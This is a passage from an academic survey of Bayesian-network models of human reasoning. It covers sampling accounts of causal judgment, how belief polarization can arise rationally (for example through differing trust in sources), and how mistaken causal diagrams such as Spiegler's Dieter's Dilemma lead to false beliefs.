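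The deadlines may have been too loose to test the sampler. For two common kinds of question, people took less than five seconds on average, so many may have finished sampling before even the shortest deadline. But that deadline did make people less accurate, and if it did so by cutting sampling short, the violations should have grown too.

### Adding a prior to the sample

The model predicts average answers better than individual ones. It estimates the probability that X is high, given that Y is high and Z is low, from a walk's visits to two states that have those values of Y and Z, one with X high and one with X low. Kolvoort, Temme and van Maanen (2023), in *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments*, simulated 10,000 walks of 12 samples and found that only 18% visited both states. Another 39% visited neither, in which case the model predicts an answer of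 50%. The remaining 43% visited just one, in which case it predicts 0% or 100%. People often answer 50%, but they seldom answer 0% or 100%.

Their remedy is to give the reasoner a prior about what the answer is likely to be. It works as if she had already made β imaginary visits to each of the two states:

answer = (visits with X high + β) / (visits with X high + visits with X low + 2β).

Suppose a walk visits the state with high X once and never visits the other. The original model gives an answer of 100%, while the Bayesian mutation sampler with β = 1 gives 2/3. The Bayesian version fitted the time-pressure data better for all 43 participants. Its typical error in predicting the average answer to a question was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the original.

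The prior also changes the explanation of Markov violations. The median estimates for the new model were about 45 samples and a β of 1.45. After 45 samples the starting point has little effect, producing a gap of only 0.01 in the worked example. But a walk visits few states with high Y and low Z, so the prior's imaginary visits count for more there and pull the answer closer to 50%. With the average number of visits from the worked example, the answers are 0.72 when Z is high and 0.66 when Z is low. Most of the violation therefore comes from having a prior and few relevant samples.

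This version may explain why deadlines had so little effect. The median walk was 40 samples with a 6-second deadline and 50 with a 20-second deadline, a difference that was not statistically reliable. In the worked example, going from 50 samples to 40 widens the gap by less than 0.01, which would be very hard to detect. But this version makes the 2025 result harder to explain. When X is present, a walk will visit fewer states where B is absent than where B is present, so the prior should still produce a violation, regardless of the arrows into Z.

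Both versions improve on the exact network by predicting that answers will vary. Across two experiments by Rottman and Hastie with 212 people, the middle 95% of answers to a simple question about the probability of one effect given the other ran from 0.19 to 0.96. If each answer comes from a new walk, even the same person should give different answers to equivalent questions. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* compared this explanation with others, and according to Rehder, new walks accounted for the variation better than unsteady responses or misread questions did.

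### Sampling without probabilities

The mutation sampler is part of a wider proposal, by Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater in 2016, that minds can reason about uncertain things by sampling, without representing probabilities. A person draws examples from memory or from a mental model and bases her judgment on them. Davis and Rehder mention earlier work that explained anchoring in this way. Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to the first number they considered, much as a short walk stays too close to its starting state. Other researchers have argued that taking only a few samples can be the rational choice when each one takes time.

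The proposal describes the mutation sampler only in part. The reasoner needs no table of joint probabilities, and she has no number for her credence in X until she counts her samples. Her memory isn't overloaded either, since a 12-sample walk on a five-variable network visits about five of its 32 states. But she has to judge how much more probable one state is than its neighbor, and Davis and Rehder assume that she uses stored strengths of the arrows to do this. A mind with no probabilities would need some other way to compare two states, such as how easily each comes to mind. The walk also doesn't get around the proofs that inference in large networks is hard. It is quick because it doesn't guarantee an answer close to the right one.

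Someone who reasons from a few mental samples makes a new estimate for each question, and her estimates may conflict with one another. She therefore doesn't follow Bayes' rule in the usual sense, which requires settled credences that obey the laws of probability and change by conditionalization. But her estimates would approach the Bayesian answer if she kept sampling, and that is enough to explain why people usually revise their beliefs in the right direction. On this account, "people are Bayesian" means that their reasoning approximates Bayesian inference.

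Even this weaker claim is hard to reconcile with Rottman and Hastie's results for a common effect. Students gave a lower average answer for one cause when they didn't know the state of the other cause than when they did, whichever state it was in. Davis and Rehder calculate their predictions from the average visits to each state, which form a single probability distribution, so their model can't produce this pattern either. Adding a prior doesn't help, because more of the visited states match the question when the other cause is unknown, so the prior should pull that answer less strongly toward 50% than it pulls the others.

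Kolvoort and colleagues found a similar problem in chains and common causes. When people knew the value of only one variable, and it was directly linked to the one they were asked about, their answers were closer to 50% than the model predicted. The researchers suggest that people take fewer samples when a question looks easy. People did answer these questions slightly faster than questions about a variable further away, taking an average of 4.3 seconds versus 4.6.

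## Why the same evidence can drive two people apart

Someone who reasons from a few mental samples may shift their belief in the wrong direction by chance, but chance doesn't explain why political opponents would regularly shift in opposite directions. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported this pattern among supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Both groups read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Afterwards, supporters said they were more convinced of the deterrent effect and opponents said they were less so.

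Psychologists call it belief polarization when two people with opposing opinions see the same evidence and both become more confident. Ross and Craig Anderson described it in 1982 as "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable". The usual explanation was that people are biased, looking for flaws in the evidence they dislike and accepting the rest. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) used Bayesian networks to show that two people can polarize even if both follow Bayes' rule exactly.

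### When Bayes' rule forbids polarization

Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a patient has disease 1 or disease 2, but agree on how probable a high cholesterol reading is with each disease. They must then agree on the likelihood ratio. If it is 3 to 1 in favor of disease 1, a doctor who gives disease 1 a probability of 0.8 should raise it to 0.92, and one who gives it 0.2 should raise it to 0.43. Their priors affect where they end up, but both should move in the same direction because the same ratio multiplies their odds. They should therefore not move apart in opposite directions. They also should not move toward each other from opposite sides, which psychologists had generally regarded as reasonable.

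A third variable can lead two people to draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose a high test reading is most common in patients who have disease 1 and low blood sugar, or disease 2 and high blood sugar. Two doctors agree about how the test works and disagree only about the patient's likely blood sugar. The doctor who expects it to be low will take a high reading as evidence for disease 1, and the doctor who expects it to be high will take the same reading as evidence for disease 2.

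Jern and colleagues allowed only disagreements of this kind. Their two reasoners share a diagram and its conditional probabilities, but may have different priors for the root variables, which are those with no arrows into them. They considered eight diagrams connecting a hypothesis H, data D and at most one further variable V. In five of these, every route from a root variable to D passes through H. Once H is settled, the root variables have no further bearing on D, so the two people agree on P(D | H) and must move in the same direction. Polarization is possible in the other three, where V can affect D without going through H:

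- H→D←V, as in the blood sugar example
- H←V→D, provided V has more than two possible values
- V→H→D with an extra arrow from V to D

Polarization doesn't require carefully chosen probabilities either. When Jern and colleagues assigned them at random in these three diagrams, between 5% and 12% of the simulated pairs polarized.

### Conflicting studies and conflicting tests

One explanation of the death penalty experiment uses the network H→D←V, where H is whether the death penalty deters crime, D is a study's result, and V is whether the expert consensus favors a deterrent effect. If the consensus is correct, a study supports the truth 90% of the time. If it is mistaken, the researchers' bias makes either result equally likely. Alice has a credence of 0.8 that the death penalty deters crime but only 0.2 that the expert consensus says it does. Bob's credences are the reverse.

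The probability that the first study supports deterrence and the second opposes it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong. Conflicting studies are therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice thinks the experts probably reject deterrence, so her credence in deterrence rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Bob thinks they probably accept it, so his falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

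Jern and colleagues say that Alice's belief in deterrence justifies her in dismissing the opposing study, but whether her credence rises or falls depends only on what she thinks about the experts. If Bob shared her view of them, his credence would rise from 0.20 to 0.31. The explanation therefore works only if each side believed that most experts disagreed with it, and Jern and colleagues had no record of whether the participants assumed this. They offer the explanation only as a possibility consistent with the 1979 results.

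They had more control in their own experiment, in which 417 people diagnosed an imaginary patient with one of four diseases, two in class L and two in class Y. Participants saw a chart of how common each disease was, judged which class the patient's disease belonged to, and then judged again after seeing two contradictory test results. The table shows a milder version of the problem, in which each test names the true disease 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

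| Disease | Prior | After tests for L1 and Y1 | After tests for L2 and Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| L2 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Y1 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Y2 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| **Credence in class Y** | **0.65** | **0.82** | **0.50** |

Y1 is eight times as common as L1, so when one test points to Y1 and the other to L1, the L1 result is probably the mistake. A doctor whose chart had the classes swapped would think L1 was the more common one, and would become more confident of class L after seeing the same two results.

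Some participants first had to say which test was more likely to be accurate. Of these, 43% became more certain after tests like those in the third column, compared with 22% of a control group whose tests named only a class. After tests like those in the last column, 63% became less certain, compared with 39% of the control group. Among participants who weren't asked the extra question, the differences were in the same directions, but the most common response to the polarizing tests was still to become less certain. People therefore gave some weight to the priors, though many changed their beliefs in the wrong direction.

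### A source that might be lying

Political opponents often disagree about whom to trust. In 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple network, claim→report←reliability, in which a source's report depends on whether the claim is true and whether the source is reliable. Because the report is a common effect of these two factors, the listener should use it to revise her credence in the claim and her trust in the source together.

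Suppose a trustworthy source reports a claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, while a deceitful source reports it with probability 0.3 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. Two listeners both start with a credence of 0.5 in the claim, but one has a credence of 0.9 that the source is trustworthy and the other 0.2. For the trusting listener, the probability of the report if the claim is true is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

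| | Trust 0.9 | Trust 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the report if the claim is true | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Probability of the report if the claim is false | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.2 | 0.62 |
| Credence in the claim after the report | 0.76 | 0.38 |

The report makes the distrustful listener less confident in the claim because she thinks the source is more likely to make it if it is false than if it is true. With these figures, a report raises a listener's confidence if her trust in the source is above 5/12 (about 0.42) and lowers it if her trust is below that.

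A report can't lower a listener's credence in a claim if untrustworthy sources simply report at random. Suppose a trustworthy source reports the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, while an untrustworthy source reports it with probability a in either case. If t is the listener's trust in the source, the probability of the report is 0.9t + (1 − t)a if the claim is true and 0.2t + (1 − t)a if it is false. The difference is 0.7t, which is never negative. When t is 0.2 and a is 0.5, the report raises credence from 0.5 to 0.57, and when t is 0 it has no effect.

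*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) explains that Bovens and Hartmann's basic model contains only perfectly reliable sources and random ones, so a single report can't move two listeners' beliefs in opposite directions. A rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson includes every degree of reliability from perfect truthfulness to consistent lying. It can represent both a listener who correctly identifies a liar and one who mistakes an honest source for a liar and so treats good evidence for a claim as evidence against it.

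Two people can still move apart when unreliable sources answer at random, if they hear two sources disagree and trust different ones. Suppose reliable sources are always right and unreliable ones toss a coin. A listener gives one source a 0.8 probability of being reliable and the other 0.2. If the more trusted source affirms a claim and the other denies it, the likelihood ratios for the claim are 9 and 2/3, and her credence rises from 0.5 to 0.86. A listener who starts at 0.5 but trusts the sources the other way round falls to 0.14. This is a less natural explanation of the 1979 experiment, because both studies were invented and the participants had no obvious reason to trust one more than the other before reading them.

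Differences in trust can also grow out of earlier disagreements. Suppose two people both trust the possibly deceitful source from earlier at 0.5, but one has a credence of 0.8 in a claim it is about to make and the other has 0.2. The source's report makes both more confident of the claim, but it raises the first person's trust in the source to 0.66 and lowers the second's to 0.33. If the source then makes an unrelated claim about which both are undecided, the first person's credence in it rises to 0.63 and the second's falls to 0.45. In experiments reported in *The bi-directional relationship between source characteristics and message content*, people revised their trust in a source according to how expected its claims were.

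### Climate messages in two countries

In the doctoral thesis *Closing the “consensus gap” by communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Cook (2016) applied a network of this kind to real political opinions. The experiment, which Cook published with the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, involved 325 Americans and 400 Australians recruited online to approximate representative samples. Randomly chosen participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Some participants, chosen independently of the first group, saw a quotation from a well-qualified climate scientist, which had only small effects. All participants then answered questions about climate change, trust in climate scientists and support for free markets, which Cook and Lewandowsky used as a measure of political outlook.

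People who read the message remembered it, estimating agreement among scientists at 91% on average, compared with 57% among those who hadn't read it. In Australia, it raised acceptance of human-caused warming most among strong supporters of free markets. In the United States, it raised acceptance among most people, but strong supporters of free markets who read it accepted human-caused warming less, and trusted climate scientists less, than similar people who hadn't.

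The evidence for this reversal is fairly weak. It comes from comparing straight lines fitted to the answers of people who read the message and people who didn't, so nobody's credence was measured before and after reading. The difference between the countries was just statistically significant for estimates of how much of recent climate change humans had caused (p = 0.042), and just missed significance on the general measure of acceptance (p = 0.060).

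In Cook and Lewandowsky's network, arrows run from free-market support to human-caused warming and trust in scientists, and from both of these to the scientific consensus. They estimated the network's eight conditional probabilities separately for each country, choosing the values that best reproduced both groups' answers. They judged the fit by its general pattern, without emphasizing its accuracy. The table gives the probability of a consensus in the American version.

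| | Scientists trustworthy | Scientists untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are causing warming | 0.77 | below 0.05 |
| Humans are not causing warming | below 0.05 | 0.84 |

An American with the highest possible support for free markets starts with a credence of 0.18 in human-caused warming, and learning of the scientific consensus lowers it to less than 0.08. The fitted network predicts that learning of the consensus will lower credence for anyone more than about two thirds of the way up the free-market scale and raise it for everyone else.

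The reversal depends on the low number in the upper right cell, which means that untrustworthy scientists would almost never agree on human-caused warming if it were real. That is a strange thing to believe, and Cook and Lewandowsky had not expected this number to matter much. They emphasize the 0.84 (only 0.48 in Australia), which they interpret as an expectation that scientists would manufacture a consensus if warming were not human-caused. That expectation can't produce the reversal by itself. Someone who thinks untrustworthy scientists would announce a consensus whatever the truth should put 0.84 in the upper right cell too. Learning of the consensus would then raise her credence from 0.18 to about 0.22, for the same reason that a random source can't reverse the direction.

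### Later attempts to find reversals

A backfire effect occurs when a message makes people more confident of the opposite. In a well-known 2010 study, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave people mock news articles suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction, followed by a correction. Cook reports that conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed the weapons. But in experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired.

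Results for the climate message also conflict. In a 2015 American experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues, the consensus message raised acceptance more among conservatives than among liberals. Cook and Lewandowsky suggest that the difference may come from their longer message, or from measuring free-market support rather than party affiliation. Either is possible, but a small effect in one sample could also be due to chance.

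The death penalty experiment has a similar record. Young, Madsen and de-Wit (2024), in *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence*, cite several later studies to show that attitudes rarely polarize in experiments of this type. They argue that this makes sense if polarization requires particular background beliefs, which only some participants will have and which these studies never measured. The rarity of polarization is evidence against the idea that people routinely interpret mixed evidence in their own side's favor. It is weaker support for the Bayesian explanation, because the original result might instead reflect the way Lord and colleagues measured polarization, which was to ask participants to rate how much their own beliefs had changed.

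Young and colleagues then deliberately made beliefs move in opposite directions by varying how independent the sources were. Suppose three newspapers each have a 0.2 chance of being wrong about a story, independently of one another. If three commentators all rely on the same paper, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2, compared with 0.008 if each relies on a different paper. A claim should therefore carry more weight when the people making it rely on more varied sources.

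In a preregistered experiment, 351 British participants read about politicians accused of misconduct such as tax evasion. Three commentators thought each politician was guilty and three thought the politician was innocent. The commentators on one side had similar backgrounds, ideologies and sources of information, while those on the other side differed from one another in these respects. Participants' belief in the politician's guilt fell by an average of 8.0 points on a 100-point scale when the similar group thought the politician was guilty, and rose by an average of 2.9 points when that group thought the politician was innocent.

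This is good evidence that people can move in opposite directions for a sensible reason. But the experimenters told participants which group was more varied, and each participant judged cases of both kinds, so the experiment doesn't quite show two people disagreeing about identical evidence. In real politics, people have to work out who is repeating whom. Young and colleagues expect them to see their opponents as less independent than their own side, since a group whose claims seem false is more likely to be sharing a mistake. Madsen, Young and de Wit (2025), in *The perceived independence of information sources has a powerful impact on polarisation*, argue from newer research that disagreements about independence play a significant part in political polarization.

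### Finding out whether a reversal was rational

A network fitted to people's responses after the fact shows that some set of background beliefs would have made those responses rational. A good fit is only weak evidence that people held those beliefs, because any change of credence is rational for someone with a suitable likelihood ratio. Cook and Lewandowsky also leave open whether expecting a manufactured consensus is itself rational. Conditionalization can't settle that, because it only specifies how a person should update the beliefs they start with when they get new evidence.

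Researchers could learn more by measuring the relevant beliefs before anyone sees the evidence. In the climate experiment, they would ask each person for her credence in human-caused warming, and how likely 97% of climate scientists would be to agree that it is happening if it were true and if it were false. Her answers determine what her new credence should be, leaving no free parameters to fit. If she thinks agreement is more likely when the claim is false, Bayes' rule requires her credence to fall. If she thinks agreement is more likely when the claim is true but her credence still falls, something else must be responsible, such as a dislike of the regulations that might follow.

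A trust rating doesn't provide enough information for this calculation. People who give scientists a low rating may think that what scientists say is unrelated to the truth, or that it is usually the opposite of the truth. Only the second opinion can justify a reversal after one report. Cook and Lewandowsky also measured trust after participants had read the message, and the message had changed it. Even trust measured beforehand may result from people's opinions about the climate. To find out whether trust causes the reversal, researchers would have to vary it, for example by giving participants different accounts of a source's record.

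In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that standard Bayesian assumptions make predictable polarization irrational, whatever people's background beliefs or patterns of trust. Under those assumptions, a person's current credence must equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. In the example of the deceitful source, the distrustful listener gives a probability of 0.55 to hearing the claim affirmed, which would lower her credence to 0.38, and 0.45 to hearing it denied, which would raise it to 0.64. The average is 0.5, where she started. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that real opinions often break this rule, because people's beliefs change in predictable ways as they sort themselves into ideological groups. He thinks such changes can still be rational, but only if we give up some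 of the standard assumptions.

An experimenter who knows which message people are about to read can predict their response without violating the rule. But the rule provides a test of the climate network. If learning of a consensus lowers a person's credence in human-caused warming, learning that there is no consensus must raise it. For the strongest American supporter of free markets, the fitted probabilities imply a rise from 0.18 to about 0.30 on hearing that climate scientists don't agree. No choice of background beliefs can make it Bayesian to become more doubtful after either message. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who makes the same mistake, growing more convinced that a roulette wheel favors red whether the ball lands on red, black or green.

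## False beliefs from a wrong causal diagram

A person with accurate data can still reach false conclusions if she combines them using a mistaken causal diagram. Economists usually assume that the people in their models have "rational expectations", which means they know the true statistical relationships among the variables that matter to them. *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2016) relaxes this assumption by giving each person her own causal diagram, which may be wrong.

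### Right frequencies in the wrong places

Spiegler's person learns from so much data that chance errors don't matter. If p is the true long-run distribution and R is her diagram, she believes

p_R(x1, …, xn) = ∏ p(xi | parents of xi in R).

This is the ordinary factorization formula for a Bayesian network, and every factor in it is a true conditional probability. She can be wrong only about which variables are the parents of which.

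In *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, Spiegler (2017) illustrates this with the "Dieter's Dilemma", in which a dieter decides whether to take a dietary supplement. Half of all people are healthy, and the supplement has no effect on health. A certain blood chemical is abnormal only in people who are ill and don't take the supplement. The true diagram is therefore supplement→chemical←health, but the dieter mistakes this symptom of illness for its cause and believes supplement→chemical→health.

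Suppose half of all people take the supplement. Out of 100 people, the numbers are:

| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Take the supplement | 25 (chemical normal) | 25 (chemical normal) |
| Don't take it | 25 (chemical normal) | 25 (chemical abnormal) |

Half of those who take the supplement are healthy, and so are half of those who don't. But the dieter thinks the supplement affects health only through the chemical, so she works out her expectations in two steps:

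1. She looks at how the chemical depends on the supplement. It is normal in all 50 people who take the supplement and in 25 of the 50 who don't.
2. She looks at how health depends on the chemical. Of the 75 people with a normal level, 50 are healthy, or 2/3. None of the 25 people with an abnormal level are.

Combining these along her chain gives

P(healthy | supplement) = 1 × 2/3 = 2/3

P(healthy | no supplement) = 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/3.

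She concludes that a worthless supplement doubles her chance of being healthy. She wrongly applies the figure of 2/3 to everyone with a normal level, whether or not they take the supplement. Among people with a normal level, half of those who take the supplement are healthy, compared with all of those who don't. Her diagram implies that these two shares are equal, so she could find her error by comparing them.

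Spiegler suggests that she may not make the comparison because her diagram draws her attention to some correlations and away from others, or because the data are hard to get. For example, she might have one set of records on supplements and the chemical, and another on the chemical and health. Spiegler's 2014 draft of *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* shows that people who fill such gaps by extrapolating from the records they have can end up with the same beliefs as people who fit a diagram to complete data.

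### When a person's choices change her data

The supplement seems less effective the more people take it, because the group with a normal chemical level then includes more ill people. If a share q of people take it, the proportion of healthy people in that group is 1/(1 + q), and the apparent benefit is half of that. The apparent benefit therefore falls from about 1/2 when almost nobody takes the supplement to about 1/4 when almost everybody does.

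This matters if the dieter learns from her own past behavior. Suppose the supplement costs her k, on a scale where good health is worth 1. If k is between 1/4 and 1/2, there is one frequency at which the apparent benefit exactly equals the cost:

q = (1 − 2k) / 2k.

If she takes the supplement less often than this, it looks worth the cost and she takes it more. If she takes it more often, it looks too expensive and she cuts back. Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behavior that produces data that justify it when the person interprets them using her own diagram. With a cost of 1/3, she takes the supplement half the time, as in the worked example. More experience won't correct her belief as long as she keeps the same diagram.

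The 2014 draft applies the reasoning from the dieter example to fiscal policy. In its model, public debt is high only when the government spends freely and growth is low, and growth doesn't depend on spending. A government that thinks debt causes low growth will expect austerity to raise growth.

An unnecessary arrow in a diagram doesn't distort a person's predictions, because with unlimited data she will learn that it makes no difference. Spiegler (2016), in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?*, also found that a person's forecasts are never systematically biased if her diagram is "perfect", meaning that any two causes of the same variable are themselves linked. The dieter's chain is perfect because no variable in it has two causes. Her forecasts of 2/3 and 1/3 average 1/2, the true rate of health, so she is wrong about what the supplement does but right about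 how many people are healthy overall.

A wrong causal chain can make unrelated variables look strongly related. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a result by Eliaz and others for normally distributed variables. Suppose salt intake and lifespan are uncorrelated, but a researcher assumes that salt affects lifespan through blood pressure. She will infer that their correlation is the product of the correlations for the two links. Both can be as high as about 0.71, so she may infer a correlation of 0.5 when the true one is zero. With a long enough chain of intermediate measures, the inferred correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1.

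### Whether people accept a wrong diagram

The dieter never tests her diagram. Ambuehl and Thysen (2024), in *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, studied whether people reject mistaken diagrams when they can easily check them. In their main experiment, 485 students in Zurich chose how much to spend on an action that might raise a cash bonus. The system also included two other variables, a number of circles and a number of squares. In each of 25 rounds, two or three advisors offered competing diagrams of the four variables, only one of which was correct. Each advisor also recommended an amount to spend and promised a payout, which the researchers had calculated by fitting that advisor's diagram to the data, much as Spiegler's person would.

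Students could look up charts showing how any two variables were related, either overall or with a third held fixed. They then picked an advisor, whose recommendation determined their spending. Their pay depended on the true system, so following a mistaken diagram could reduce it. A sample of the American public did a simpler version with three variables. Ambuehl and Thysen used the pattern of choices across rounds to estimate how many people followed each strategy.

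| Use of the data | Students | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently found the correct diagram | almost 40% | 5% |
| Used overall correlations, but not those with a third variable held fixed | 15% | 20% |
| Made no effective use of correlations | 45% | 75% |

Many people instead judged the advice by its appeal. About 15% of the students and over 40% of the public chose the advisor who promised the most, while 30% of the students and 40% of the public chose the one who recommended spending the least. Among the students, 23% preferred more complicated diagrams and 10% preferred simpler ones.

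*Choice with Competing Models* (Ambuehl and Thysen, 2025) reports a redesigned experiment in which 414 students did better. About three fifths consistently rejected diagrams that conflicted with the data. The students had no hints about which of the 18 charts to open, and the median student opened only four. When students opened charts that held a third variable fixed, they mostly chose ones for which the two diagrams implied different results. They seem to have worked out what each diagram implied and then checked it. Tripling the stakes made no difference, which suggests that the students who failed lacked ability rather than motivation.

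These results show that people, or at least students, sometimes give up a wrong diagram when they see data. But the students had no reason to care whether circles affected squares, and they always had a rival diagram to compare. The dieter has only her own diagram, and may have held it for years. The results from the public also suggest that many people would keep a mistaken diagram even while looking at the relevant charts.

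Other experiments tested whether a diagram changes what people do. In a 2022 study by Kendall and Charles, participants saw a table of data and an explanation based on a chain or a common effect, and their choices shifted toward the action the explanation recommended. However, Ambuehl and colleagues point out that each explanation ended by telling participants which action to choose more often, and that this advice had a similar effect without any explanation. Participants may therefore have followed the advice without adopting the diagram.

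Ambuehl and Huang tested personal equilibrium more directly in 2025. In some cases they changed the system so that the theory predicted more frequent action, and in others so that it predicted several possible equilibria. They report that behavior changed in the predicted directions but by much less than predicted, possibly because people's choices were partly random.

### Stopping an inference too soon

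Someone with the right diagram can still make errors if she doesn't follow its implications far enough. *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) models such a person. In Pearl's message passing, evidence travels along every link in the network, but in their model it travels along only some routes.

The person considers the unknown variables one at a time. For each one, the modeler specifies which other variables the person takes into account and which routes she follows from them through the diagram. Her belief about that variable is the conditional probability calculated from those routes alone, and she multiplies these probabilities to get a belief about all the unknowns together. In the version that Ellis and Spiegler use most, she can follow a limited number of links from anything she has observed, but none from anything she has only supposed or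 inferred. She therefore does no contingent thinking, which is economists' term for reasoning from unobserved possibilities.

One consequence is correlation neglect, or treating related things as independent. Suppose the weather is bad half the time, and each of two flights has a 0.9 chance of delay in bad weather and a 0.1 chance in good weather. Each flight then has a 0.5 chance of delay overall. A traveler who hasn't seen the forecast and overlooks that the weather affects both flights multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and gets a 0.25 chance that both will be late. The correct figure is 0.41, the average of 0.81 in bad weather and 0.01 in good weather.

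If she then sees the forecast, she reasons correctly from it, and her credence moves to 0.81 or 0.01. Her credence before was 0.25, but the average of the credences she might have next is 0.41. She therefore breaks the rule that Dorst used to argue against Bayesian accounts of polarization, even though she makes no mistake once she knows the weather.

Ellis and Spiegler use the same idea to explain the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to pay too much. Suppose an object is worth the sum of two bidders' private estimates, each equally likely to be 20 or 80. A bidder whose own estimate is 20 expects the object to be worth 20 + 50 = 70. But if she can outbid her rival only when the rival's estimate is low, the object is worth 20 + 20 = 40 whenever she wins. To see this before bidding, she would have to imagine that she has won, infer that the rival bid low, and conclude that the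 rival's estimate was low. If she can't reason from a win that hasn't happened, she will treat winning as unrelated to the rival's estimate.

In an open auction, a bidder can see her rival's bid and has to reason back only one link. In experiments, bidders have done better in open auctions than in sealed ones. Similarly, Ellis and Spiegler cite experiments in which committee members voted more sensibly after seeing the other votes, and traders learned from a price they had seen but not from one they had to imagine. The model explains all of these results with one assumption.

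The Monty Hall problem requires a different assumption. Its diagram is car→opened door←contestant's pick. The contestant has observed her own pick and the opened door, so she has no need to reason from anything hypothetical. Ellis and Spiegler assume that she follows only single links. She then reasons from the opened door to the car's position but ignores her own pick, because the route from her pick to the car has two links. If the host opens the third door, this calculation gives each closed door a probability of 1/2, so she sees no reason to switch. (Ellis and Spiegler describe this belief as the same as her prior, but that can't be right, since the opened door has no car behind it.)

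This explains the usual wrong answer of 50–50, but not why most people prefer to stay with their first door, since a person who thinks the chances are equal should be indifferent. It is also somewhat at odds with Ellis and Spiegler's treatment of the auction, where they allow two links, because a contestant who could follow two links would solve the Monty Hall problem. They suggest that people have trouble reasoning across a common effect, rather than following a long route. That is plausible, but a modeler who can choose the routes separately for each puzzle can fit many errors after the fact.

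Ellis and Spiegler propose a test using number puzzles similar to Kakuro. Suppose a player knows that A + B = 10 and A + C = 12. A hint that A is 4 lets her work out B and C in one step each. A hint that B is 6 is just as informative, but she must first infer A and then use A to infer C. If people can't reason from what they have only inferred, the hint about B should help them less than the hint about A.

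### Finding out which diagram someone holds

The simplest way to learn about someone's causal diagram is to ask her which things affect which, or to have her draw the arrows. But she may invent a diagram to answer the question and not use it when she makes a decision. Researchers can also try to infer the diagram from her judgments, which is difficult because different diagrams can fit the same judgments. Observational data can distinguish only 11 groups among the 25 possible diagrams of three variables.

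The dieter's chain is in the same group as two other diagrams. Suppose three people each fit a different one of these three diagrams to the data in the worked example, and a fourth person uses the true diagram. The table shows the probability of health each person would give in answer to three questions.

| Diagram | For someone seen taking the supplement | If everyone had to take the supplement | If a drug made everyone's chemical normal |
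|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement→chemical→health | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Supplement←chemical→health | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Supplement←chemical←health | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Supplement→chemical←health (true) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first question distinguishes only the true diagram from the rest. The other two, which are about interventions, together distinguish the three mistaken diagrams from one another. Some evidence suggests that people answer such questions as this method requires. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Hagmayer and Sloman that compared a chain with a common cause. Participants drew the same conclusions from both diagrams when they only observed an action, but different ones when someone had deliberately chosen it.

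It is harder to tell whether a person has a wrong diagram or follows a right one only part of the way. Ellis and Spiegler prove that if the true diagram has at most one route between any two variables, as in the auction, their limited reasoner's beliefs match those of someone who reasons fully from a single diagram, which may be wrong. A researcher can help separate the two explanations by changing what the person observes. A bidder whose diagram has no arrow from the rival's estimate to the rival's bid won't learn anything about the estimate from seeing the bid. Seeing it should help a bidder who has the right diagram but can't reason from hypothetical events. Bidders' better results in open auctions are therefore evidence against the missing arrow.

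Choices can also reveal how people reason, but they are noisy. In simulations for their 2024 experiment, Ambuehl and Thysen found that they couldn't reliably identify each student's strategy, even with 25 choices per student. They could estimate only what share of the group used each strategy.

A person's judgments may also fit no diagram. Ambuehl and Huang tested for this using data with the structure of the Dieter's Dilemma. They proved that only the chain could justify a belief that the action helps. Anyone who holds the chain must also believe that the action makes no difference once the intermediate variable is fixed, but participants' answers violated this requirement. The answers also violated the requirements that Ambuehl and Huang derived for anyone who is unsure of the diagram and averages over several.

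## Does a network that fits people's judgments explain them?

Researchers have often found a network that fits people's judgments fairly well, although Ambuehl and Huang's participants gave answers that fit no diagram. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what a good fit shows. People may reason with something like the network, or in some other way that gives similar answers. The researchers may also have adjusted the network until it fitted. Most of this dispute is about Bayesian models of the mind in general, but the arguments apply to networks too.

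### Right answers without a mechanism

In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that many Bayesian modelers neglect how the mind works. They compared purely computational-level models to behaviorism, the school of psychology that tried to predict behavior without describing anything inside the head. They wanted Bayesians to keep their models but connect them to research on mental mechanisms and representation.

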